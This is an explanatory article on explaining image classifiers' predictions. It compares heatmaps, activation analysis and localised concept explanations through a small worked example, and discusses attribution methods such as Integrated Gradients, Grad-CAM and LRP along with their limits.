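# Heatmaps, hidden activations and localised concepts: three ways to explain a vision model's prediction

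## Three ways to explain what a vision model did

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "horse" or "ship". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from labelled example pictures instead of having engineers write them by hand. These rules take the form of millions of numbers that mean little to a human reader. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to explain, in a form people can follow, why such a system gave a particular output.

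XAI offers three broad styles of explanation for a single prediction. A heatmap colours the picture according to how much each pixel or region counted towards the label. Activation analysis looks at what the units inside the network responded to. A localised concept explanation lists the learned visual properties that contributed to the label, along with how much each contributed and where it appears in the picture. All three are post-hoc, meaning they examine a trained network without changing it. That makes them easy to apply, but Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, warn that a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate calculation and may not match what the model did.

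### From pixels to a class score

A digital picture reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The classic design for vision, the convolutional neural network, passes this grid through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, say three by three. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the picture.

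Suppose a 3 × 3 filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and is applied to a grey picture whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0.1) and bright on the right (0.9), the total is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4. Over a patch of even brightness, it is 0. Over the mirror image of the first patch, it is −2.4, which is then set to 0. The filter therefore responds to vertical edges that are brighter on the right, anywhere in the picture.

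Each such total is an activation. A detector applied at every position is a channel, and the grid of totals it produces is the channel's activation map. The next layer takes these maps as its input, so its filters respond to combinations of edges, and filters in later layers respond to larger patterns. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article about the image classifier GoogLeNet, follows this build-up from edges in the early layers to shapes and parts of objects in the later ones. The article treats a layer's output as a cube of activations, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for the channel.

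Training adjusts the model's weights so that it labels more images correctly, and channels come to detect whatever helps with that. Nobody chooses these features in advance. People name the channels afterwards by studying what makes them respond, and a name like "floppy ear" loses information. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* reports that GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear channels, which appear to differ in the length and droopiness of the ears they respond to and in what surrounds those ears.

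The last step turns activations into one score per possible label. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, describe a simple version. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer. Adding up the whole activation map gives one total per channel:

$$F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Every class $c$ has a weight $w_k^c$ for every channel, and the class score is the weighted sum of the totals:

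$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k$$

A channel with a positive weight counts for the class, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with a weight of zero has no effect. The first step is usually called global average pooling. An average differs from a sum only by a fixed factor, which the weights can absorb. Many networks also add a constant to each score, but Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. Their networks had to tell 1,000 classes apart. In the one built from GoogLeNet, the last convolutional layer had 1,024 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so each score is computed from about 200,000 activations.

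A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. Two classes with scores of 4 and 2 get probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do two classes with scores of 10 and 8, because only the differences matter. Each class's probability therefore depends on the scores of all the other classes too. The score $S_c$ depends only on the activations and the weights for one class, so it is easier to divide up.

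Wan and colleagues divide the pipeline into a feature extractor, which turns the picture into activations, and a classifier head, which turns activations into scores. They report that most research on explaining these models focuses on the head and the features that reach it. Research on the extractor is at an early stage and mostly concerns its top layers, where channels are more likely to correspond to something a person would recognise.

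### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as why a model labelled a particular picture "horse". A global explanation describes the model in general, such as which visual properties it relies on to label horses. Medicine needs both kinds of explanation. A pathologist may want to know which features of one tissue sample led to the label "tumour". According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), global methods are more useful for checking that a model picks up clinically relevant features across a whole patient population. One of its examples is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a property that people defined beforehand, such as dead tissue, influences the predictions.

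Some explanations fall between local and global. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) treats scope as a range and notes that global techniques also work on a subgroup of the data. Wan and colleagues call explanations of a class or a concept "semi-local".

It is risky to infer a model's reasons for a single prediction from its overall behaviour, or the reverse, because the features a neural network relies on can change from picture to picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labels ships. For some ships the best evidence was the wheelhouse, and for others it was the sails or the bow. The average of all the heatmaps pointed to the centre of the image, which is accurate for ships in general but explains almost nothing about how the network labelled any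 particular one. It is also a mistake to treat a sensible explanation of one picture as evidence that the model uses sensible features on every picture.

### Where, what, and which concepts in this picture

A heatmap is a local explanation that shows where the evidence for a prediction was, but not what the network detected there. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, show three faces that a network sorted into three age groups. The heatmaps highlight the eyes in all three, but they don't show which features of the eyes mattered. On the paper's interpretation, large irises and round eyes counted towards "3 to 7" in one face, and heavy wrinkles around the eyes counted towards "60 and over" in another.

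Activation analysis shows what a network's units respond to. Its global form collects the images that activate a channel most strongly, and a person then judges what they have in common. Its local form shows the channel's activation map for the image being explained. Neither form accounts for how the rest of the network uses the response, so a channel can respond strongly to something in the image that did not affect the predicted label.

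A localised concept explanation identifies which concepts the network used for a prediction, how much each contributed, and where each appeared in the picture. The best-known method is Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which traces a score backwards through chosen channels. Achtibat and colleagues call this style "glocal", a term still used by researchers who work on it, because it combines local information (which channels mattered for this picture) with global information (what those channels stand for in general).

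The cube of activations makes it easier to see how the styles are related. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* points out that a heatmap adds up over all the channels at each position, which hides which detector mattered. Adding up over the positions instead gives each channel a single number but loses the location. Keeping every cell preserves both kinds of information but leaves the reader with tens of thousands of numbers. One interface in the article shows the channels that contributed most to a class, with an activation map for any channel the user points at, but even a few hundred channels can overwhelm a reader. To address this, the 2018 article uses matrix factorisation to sort the activations for one picture into a handful of groups, each a combination of positions and channels. Each picture needs its own set of groups. Glocal methods, which came later, address the same problem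 by keeping the channels, picking out those that contributed most to the prediction and mapping where each contribution came from.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of robustness and explanation methods, credits CRP with covering both "where" and "what", but it describes the method's purpose and doesn't test how well it works. The two papers that introduced CRP and extended it to object detection share most of their authors, mainly at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Both papers also assume that each channel is one concept, which is convenient but may be wrong for many channels.

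### Who asks for explanations

Developers mostly want to find faults, especially shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object. A shortcut is also called a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Lapuschkin and colleagues found a famous case in an older type of classifier (not a neural network) that scored well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photo collection. About a fifth of the horse photos had a small source tag in a corner, and the classifier had come to rely on the tag. When the researchers grouped the heatmaps for "horse" by similarity, they found four strategies that the accuracy figures had not revealed. One used the horse and its rider, two used the source tag (one in upright pictures, the other in wide ones), and one used wooden hurdles and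 other surroundings of horse riding.

Auditors and domain experts have other questions. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups audiences by their goals and knowledge. Auditors check fairness, robustness and compliance, and need structured explanations that fit the regulations. Doctors and bankers, who act on a model's output, are experts in their field but know little about the technology. In *GFGE* (2026), a framework for combining explanation methods, experts ask whether a prediction agrees with domain knowledge, while a person affected by the outcome may ask what could change it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity end users want.

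In practice, developers have also used local explanations, although Dhar and colleagues suggest that global methods typically serve developers and auditors, while local ones serve the people who deal with single cases. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. Engineers were the main users of local explanations, which they used for debugging, and no interviewee reported a global method in deployment. Those interviews are old by the standards of the field, but the table of methods that Dhar and colleagues provide also lists gradient-based attribution, a family of local methods that includes many heatmaps, as best suited to developers and auditors.

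In their interviews, Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated the expert's judgement as the standard an explanation had to meet. This standard fails when a model relies on a shortcut. A correct explanation of the horse classifier would point to the source tag, and any expert on horses would find it absurd. Explanations should be judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they match what the model used, and plausibility to a person is a poor guide to that.

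### A network small enough to work by hand

Hurdles are a harder case than source tags because a hurdle belongs in many scenes with horses. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) uses a picture of a horse, its rider and a hurdle to compare a heatmap, an activation analysis and a localised concept explanation. The example below uses an invented network and a version of the same scene, simplified so that every number fits in a small table.

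The picture has three regions: horse, hurdle and rider. The last layer has four channels, and each has a nonzero activation in only one region.

| Channel | Region | Activation | Weight for "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, "horse body" | horse | 2 | 2 |
| B, "vertical bar" | hurdle | 1 | 1 |
| C, "person" | rider | 4 | 0 |
| D, "brown patch" | horse | 1 | −1 |

Since each channel responds in a single region, its total $F_k$ is just the activation in the table. The score for "horse" is

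$$S_{\text{horse}} = 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 + 0 \times 4 + (-1) \times 1 = 4 + 1 + 0 - 1 = 4$$

The weights are arbitrary, but training could plausibly produce similar ones. If hurdles appeared mainly in the training set's horse pictures, "vertical bar" would get a positive weight. "Person" would get a weight near zero if people appeared as often without horses as with them, and "brown patch" could get a negative one if brown patches were more common in pictures of cows and dogs.

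The toy example is simpler than a real network in two ways. Its channel names are correct by definition, whereas a real channel may respond to several unrelated things in several places. Its score is also a weighted sum of activations, so we know exactly what each channel added. A deep network has many layers between the pixels and the score, most of which set negative totals to zero, and an explanation method has to choose a rule for dividing the credit as it works back through them.

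## Making and reading a heatmap

To make a heatmap, a method has to divide one output score among the parts of the picture. For the invented network this takes only addition. Its score for "horse" is 4, made up of 4 from "horse body", 1 from "vertical bar", 0 from "person" and −1 from "brown patch". The first and last of these channels both respond in the horse region, so the regions get

$$R_{\text{horse}} = 4 - 1 = 3, \qquad R_{\text{hurdle}} = 1, \qquad R_{\text{rider}} = 0$$

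These values, called relevances, add up to the score. If red marks positive relevance, the map would show the horse in bright red and the hurdle in pale red, and leave the rider blank.

In a deep network, the effect of one pixel depends on the values of others, so there is no single correct way to divide the score among the pixels. The main heatmap methods divide it differently, and each leaves some choices to the user.

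### Gradients

The simplest method takes the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

A large $g_i$ means that a tiny change to pixel $i$ would change the score for class $c$ a lot. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the slopes for all the pixels. The user chooses the class and whether to plot the slopes with their signs or only their sizes.

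However, the slope can fail to show how much an input contributes to the output. For example, a unit's output might rise with its input until both reach 1 and then stay flat. If the input is 2, the slope is 0, yet removing the input would reduce the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. Raw gradient maps of photographs also often look like scattered noise. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly altered copies of the picture, which requires one forward and one backward run per copy.

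Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by following the slope all the way from a baseline picture $x'$, often plain black, to the real picture $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For the saturated unit, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the full contribution of 1. In general, the values add up to the picture's score minus the baseline's score, a property called completeness. A computer approximates the integral in steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward run. Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, gives 20 to 300 steps as typical.

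The choice of baseline can change the heatmap a great deal. With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so the coat of a black horse gets no relevance however much the network depends on it. Other options are a grey or blurred picture, or an average over many training pictures. In the invented network, if we treat the activations as the inputs and use a baseline of all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives 3, 1 and 0 for the three regions. If the baseline is instead a picture with the same hurdle but no horse or rider, the difference to be explained is 4 − 1 = 3. The horse region gets all of it and the hurdle gets 0. Both maps are correct, but a developer looking for shortcuts would find the hurdle only on the first.

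### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the activation maps of a convolutional layer. It grew out of the pooled network that Zhou and colleagues described, where the score is a weighted sum of channel totals. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

$$S_c = \sum_{x,y}\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

The inner sum is the amount that position $(x,y)$ adds to the score. Plotting it gives a class activation map, or CAM. This only works if the network ends in pooling followed by a single weighted sum. Grad-CAM extends the idea to other convolutional networks by replacing the weight with the channel's average slope over all $Z$ positions:

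$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L^c(x,y) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

In the invented network, the slope of the score with respect to each activation is the channel's weight, so the four values of $\alpha$ are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The horse region gets 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, the hurdle gets 1 and the rider gets 0. Setting negative values to zero changes nothing here. If "vertical bar" had a weight of −1, though, the hurdle would also get 0, and evidence against "horse" would look the same as no evidence.

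Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward run, and the user has to choose the layer. A late layer gives a coarse map. In a picture 224 pixels wide, for example, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the software stretches and smooths the grid to fit the picture. Earlier layers have finer grids, but their gradients are noisier.

Most of the many variants now available change how the channels get their weights. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the picture with each activation map and uses the resulting score as that channel's weight, which takes an extra forward run for every channel. Finer-CAM explains why the score for one class is higher than the score for a similar class. If a hurdle added 1 to the scores for both "horse" and "donkey", it would appear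 on an ordinary map for "horse" but not on a Finer-CAM map comparing the two.

### Covering parts of the picture

Perturbation methods change the picture and watch the score. They need no access to the inside of the network, so they also work on a model that someone can only query. Occlusion is the most direct. It covers one patch at a time, for example with a grey square, and records how far the score falls:

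$$R_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with patch } p \text{ covered})$$

Blanking the invented network's input regions one at a time lowers the score by 3, 1 and 0, so occlusion agrees with the other methods. The user chooses the patch size and what replaces each patch. A picture divided into 196 patches takes 197 forward runs. The network may never have seen a grey square in training, so the square itself may cause part of the fall in the score.

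Occlusion fails when two parts of the picture can substitute for each other. Suppose a photo has two source tags, and the score rises by 1 if at least one of them is visible. Covering only one tag leaves the score unchanged, so each gets a relevance of 0, although together they add 1 to the score.

RISE covers many places at once. It makes $N$ random masks, runs the network on each masked picture, and gives a pixel a high value if the score tended to be high when that pixel was visible:

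$$R_i = \frac{1}{N q}\sum_{m=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot M_m)\, M_m(i)$$

Here $M_m(i)$ is 1 if mask $m$ leaves pixel $i$ visible and 0 if the mask hides it, $\odot$ multiplies the picture by the mask pixel by pixel, and $q$ is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible. The user chooses the number and coarseness of the masks. A stable map usually takes thousands of runs.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out winnings among the members of a team. It adds the $n$ regions of the picture one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each region changes the score when it arrives:

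$$\Phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big)$$

Here $T$ is a set of visible regions, and $v(T)$ is the expected score when only those regions are known. In the photo with two source tags, whichever tag is revealed first adds 1 to the score and the other adds 0, so averaging over both orders gives each tag ½. This seems fairer than occlusion, which gives both tags 0. However, the exact calculation uses every subset of regions, and 196 patches have about $10^{59}$ subsets, so practical versions use a sample.

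The user of SHAP must also decide what to put in place of a missing region. Filling it in from other pictures, regardless of what surrounds it, can produce scenes that never occur. Filling it in with whatever usually accompanies the visible regions keeps the scenes realistic, but a region that the model ignores can then get credit because it tends to appear next to one that the model uses.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

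Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with the score at the output and hands it back one layer at a time. Let $a_i$ be the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer. Unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, whose total input is $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$. If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, unit $i$ receives a share in proportion to its contribution:

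$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

The shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance as the one above it, a property called conservation. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current that flows into a junction must equal the current that flows out. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) points out that conservation is exact if the network has no biases (constants added to a unit's total) or if the rule leaves them out. Relevance passes unchanged through the step that sets negative totals to zero.

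In the last step of the invented network, the contributions are 4, 1, 0 and −1. These add up to 4, which is also the relevance to share out, so each channel receives its own contribution. The regions receive 3, 1 and 0, which is the same map Grad-CAM gave. The two methods agree because the last step is linear. The slope of the score is the weight, so both methods multiply each activation by its weight. With more layers between the activations and the score, Grad-CAM would average the slopes over all positions while LRP would follow each contribution separately, and the maps would usually differ.

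The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 and −9.9, its total is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 100 and −99. Several variants address this:

$$\varepsilon:\ \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}R_j \qquad\quad \gamma:\ \frac{a_i(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}R_j \qquad\quad z^+:\ \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}R_j$$

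The symbol $w^+$ stands for the weight if it is positive and for 0 otherwise. The epsilon rule makes the denominator larger, which shrinks the shares and lets some relevance disappear. (When $z_j$ is negative, implementations subtract $\varepsilon$ instead.) The gamma rule boosts positive contributions, and the z-plus rule drops negative ones altogether. On the invented network, with values of epsilon and gamma that make the effect easy to see, the rules give:

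| Rule | "Horse body" | "Vertical bar" | "Brown patch" | Horse region | Hurdle region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 4 |
| Z-plus | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Under z-plus the evidence against "horse" is gone from the explanation, although it did lower the score.

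People often use different rules in different layers. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested single rules and combinations, as well as special rules for the input layer. A tutorial, *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), reports that a rule that keeps some negative evidence worked well on one network, while a version equivalent to z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) says the main issue with these rules is that people need to tune and mix them for each dataset.

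In a network that only sets negative totals to zero and has no biases, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the gradient multiplied by the input, an equivalence that *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses to interpret its own maps. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) therefore overstates its case when it argues that LRP avoids the noise of gradients because it does not rely on them. The argument is more reasonable for the gamma and z-plus rules, which change the calculation. LRP is fast, since it needs one forward and one backward run. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites timings of 1 to 2 seconds for LRP and 108 seconds for SHAP.

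### When the maps disagree

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros, Grad-CAM, occlusion and LRP's basic rule all give the same map for the invented network, because its score is a plain sum. On real networks, attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings of the features). They conclude that no method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A map labelled only "Integrated Gradients" is incomplete because the label doesn't state which baseline was used.

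Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on CAM-style methods and found that the papers used different protocols to measure faithfulness, accuracy of location, robustness and computational demands, which means many of the results can't be compared. They also warn that a visually sharp map may be unfaithful. Guided backpropagation, for example, produces crisp outlines that barely change when the network's weights are randomised.

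Retraining a network can also change its heatmaps. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between the maps of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The study treats this as a failure of consistency, on the view that equivalent models should get the same explanation. But models with similar accuracy may compute different functions, in which case their explanations should differ. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using one model's heatmap to discover which features matter in medicine than against using it to explain that model.

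### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau and colleagues study what a person can infer about a model from its attributions. The paper covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's score minus the model's average score on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of simpler models, the model's attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

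The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose the brightness of a region is 0.8 and the baseline is 0. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at a brightness of 0.8, and is still rising there. In another, the score also starts at 0, but it rises above 1 and is falling when it returns to 1 at 0.8. Both methods give the region an attribution of 1 in both models, because the score went from 0 to 1 in each. Yet making the region slightly brighter would raise the first model's score and lower the second's.

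The main theorem generalises this. If someone uses the attributions to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a given input, no decision rule is guaranteed to perform better than random guessing. A rule that gets better at recognising models that fit one claim gets worse, by at least as much, at recognising models that fit the other. The result applies to tasks such as finding spurious features and advising a person on what to change to get a different outcome.

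The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour further away. Neural networks easily satisfy this. Second, the question must be about the model's behaviour near the input, while the baseline extends beyond that neighbourhood. The attribution then depends on distant behaviour that is irrelevant to the answer. The theorem does not apply to the invented network because we know that it is linear, so dividing the attribution of "horse body" by its activation, 4 ÷ 2, gives its exact weight.

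The theorem shows that an attribution method can satisfy completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients does, and still do no better than guessing. This is a worst-case result, so it leaves open how well such methods do on a typical trained network. Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, and Integrated Gradients is a counterexample to it for completeness and linearity.

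Once the question is precise, one can test it directly on the model. For example, one can find out whether brightening a region raises the score by brightening it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that repeated queries of this kind can outperform complex attribution methods. The theorem covers only methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes the raw gradient, a measure of local slope. LRP does not fit the theorem's framework neatly either, because two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP maps.

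A method that falls outside the theorem is not necessarily useful. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows the possible models down to a less complex set than the prediction alone does. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. It becomes informative if we also know that the model's slopes and curvature are small, or if the explanation is guaranteed to hold for nearby inputs as well. The proofs cover tabular data, and the paper leaves images to future work.

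A heatmap can also highlight a region that has no statistical connection with the label. Suppose the brightness of an animal's coat helps to identify it but also varies with the weather. A network could correct for the weather by subtracting the brightness of the sky, and the sky would then get relevance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and SHAP among the methods that give relevance to such features, and describes this as a flaw. It may be useful to a developer, since changing the sky would change the score, but it would mislead a scientist who takes the highlighted region as a sign of the animal.

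### What a heatmap shows, and what it hides

Despite these problems, heatmaps are a sensible first check. Gradients, Grad-CAM and LRP need only the trained network and the picture, not another dataset or a list of concepts. Each map is also specific to one output. Suppose the invented network had a second class, "cyclist", with a weight of 1 for "person" and 0 for everything else. The map for "cyclist" would assign 4 to the rider and 0 to the horse and the hurdle, so the two classes would have different maps for the same picture.

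Heatmaps are probably most useful for quickly spotting when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. If a map for "horse" highlights a source tag in the corner, people can see that something is wrong without understanding the network. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, reports that attribution maps were enough for people to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. A shortcut inside the object itself, such as a texture on the horse's coat, would not stand out on the map.

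In the invented network, the horse region scored 3, the sum of +4 from "horse body" and −1 from "brown patch". Another network might have a single channel there that contributed 3, and the two maps would be identical, whatever colours were used. But if the horse changed colour and the brown patch disappeared, the first network's score for "horse" would rise from 4 to 5, while the second network's would not change. A region can even be blank because strong evidence for and against the class cancels out, say +4 and −4.

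Achtibat and colleagues describe a heatmap as many processes inside the model superimposed on one another. As with the eyes in their three faces, a highlighted bird's head doesn't show whether colour or shape mattered. Their heatmaps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species. *Signal or noise?* found the same ambiguity in heart traces, where a highlighted T-wave (the bump that follows each beat) could mean that its height, its shape or the length of the interval it ends mattered.

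This ambiguity arises when LRP combines the invented network's separate channel values, 4 and −1, into one number for the horse region, so a better rule for distributing relevance would not remove it.

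## Reading the activations of hidden units

Activation analysis examines each channel separately instead of adding them together as a heatmap does. It describes how strongly each channel responds to a particular picture and what the channel responds to in general.

### One channel on one picture

To see where a channel responds, one runs the picture through the network, resizes the channel's activation map to match the picture and overlays it. In the invented network, the map for "person" is bright over the rider and dark everywhere else. A real layer can have hundreds of channels, so people often rank them by total or highest activation and look at the top few.

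In the invented network, "person" ranks first, with an activation of 4 but a weight of zero for "horse". The table below also includes the "cyclist" class from the heatmap example.

| Channel | Activation | Contribution to "horse" | Contribution to "cyclist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, "person" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A, "horse body" | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| B, "vertical bar" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D, "brown patch" | 1 | −1 | 0 |

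Anyone who used this ranking to explain "horse" would conclude that the network relied on the rider. The ranking suits "cyclist" only by luck, because the activations do not change with the class one wants to explain. It also ranks "vertical bar" and "brown patch" equally, although one raises the score for "horse" and the other lowers it.

An activation shows that the network detected something, but not that the prediction depended on it. Achtibat and colleagues find that the images that activate a channel most are not always the ones where the model uses it, so they also choose reference images by relevance.

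Raw activations are hard to compare across channels, even as a measure of presence. If we multiply every activation of "vertical bar" by 10 and divide its weight by 10, the network computes the same scores, but "vertical bar" now has an activation of 10 and ranks first. It is safer to compare a channel's activation with its activations on other pictures. If "person" often reaches 20 on other pictures, then 4 is a weak response.

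Activation maps from deep layers are as coarse as the Grad-CAM maps made from them. Each cell's value depends on a wider area of the picture than the square it covers, so the smooth edges of a map stretched to fit the picture make it look more precise than it is. In vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the picture into patches and mixes information between them, a response can appear away from the thing that caused it.

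Activation analysis needs no chosen output, so it can find features that a heatmap for one class would never reveal. The heatmap for "horse" left the rider blank, and a developer who looked only at that map would not learn that the network detects people. This could matter if someone kept the four channels and trained new weights to recognise cyclists, because "person" would probably become the most important channel. Networks often learn to detect things they were not explicitly trained to detect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained to classify places that developed a unit that responds to table lamps.

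### Collecting the pictures that activate a channel most

An activation map shows where a channel responded in one picture, but it takes more pictures to work out what the channel detects. The usual approach is to run a whole dataset through the network and keep the pictures with the strongest responses, often nine of them. Since a channel has many activations per picture, one has to choose how to turn them into a single number. The two common choices are the sum and the maximum:

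$$T_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad T_{\text{max}} = \max_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$$

Ranking pictures by the sum of a unit's activations can select different pictures from ranking them by the maximum. Suppose a "person" unit has an activation of 4 at only one position in a close-up of a rider, and an activation of 1 at each of ten positions in a picture of a distant crowd. The crowd has the larger sum (10 against 4), but the rider has the larger maximum (4 against 1). Achtibat and colleagues note that the sum tends to find pictures where the feature appears in several places. The maximum finds stronger and more local examples, but these can be harder to interpret because the feature may fill only a small part of the picture.

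One remedy is to show only the patches that activate a feature most strongly. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does this because it found that features in early layers often respond to just a few patches, sometimes only one, so the full picture reveals little about them. A language model that accepts images can then name the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to give the model the pictures that activate the feature most and ask for a description. It also tries versions that hide the inactive patches or colour the picture by activation.

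The pictures that activate a channel most strongly can mislead whoever names it, whether a person or a model. They can only show what the dataset contains, and things that occur together are hard to separate. If every strong example of a vertical bar in the dataset were a hurdle, a channel that responds to vertical bars would naturally be named "hurdle", and nobody would expect it to respond to a garden fence. Some channels also respond to several unrelated things, and the top nine pictures may show only one of them.

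### Synthesising a picture

Instead of searching a dataset, one can construct a picture that activates the channel as strongly as possible. The method is called activation maximisation, and its results are known as feature visualisations. It uses gradients, as the simplest heatmaps do, but takes the slope of a hidden unit's activation in place of a class score. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic step, which moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation $f$:

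$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}$$

The user chooses the step size $\eta$ and when to stop. For the 3 × 3 edge filter described earlier, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, the slope for each pixel is its weight. If the image starts as an even grey of 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, then after one step the left column is at 0.4 and the right column at 0.6, so the response is 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.6. After five steps, the left column is black, the right column is white and the response is 3, the highest possible. The middle column is still grey, because it has no effect on the response.

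In a deep network the slopes change with every step, and the process may stop at a local maximum, where no small change helps but a very different picture would do better. Without constraints, it also tends to produce noise. Researchers therefore add regularisers, rules that favour natural-looking pictures, or shift and rotate the picture slightly between steps. This makes the results easier to read, but some of what appears in them comes from the rules. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) makes this criticism of hand-designed regularisers. It also argues that methods using text prompts to steer an image generator lose information when they turn images into words.

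A synthetic picture is meant to improve on real photographs by containing only what the channel responds to. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces in photographs, but a synthetic picture could show the eyes alone if they are enough to activate the channel.

### Matching channels to labels

Network Dissection names channels using a dataset called Broden instead of relying on a person to name them. People had already marked objects, parts, materials and other properties in Broden's pictures, in most cases pixel by pixel. The method measures how well each channel's activations outline each of these concepts.

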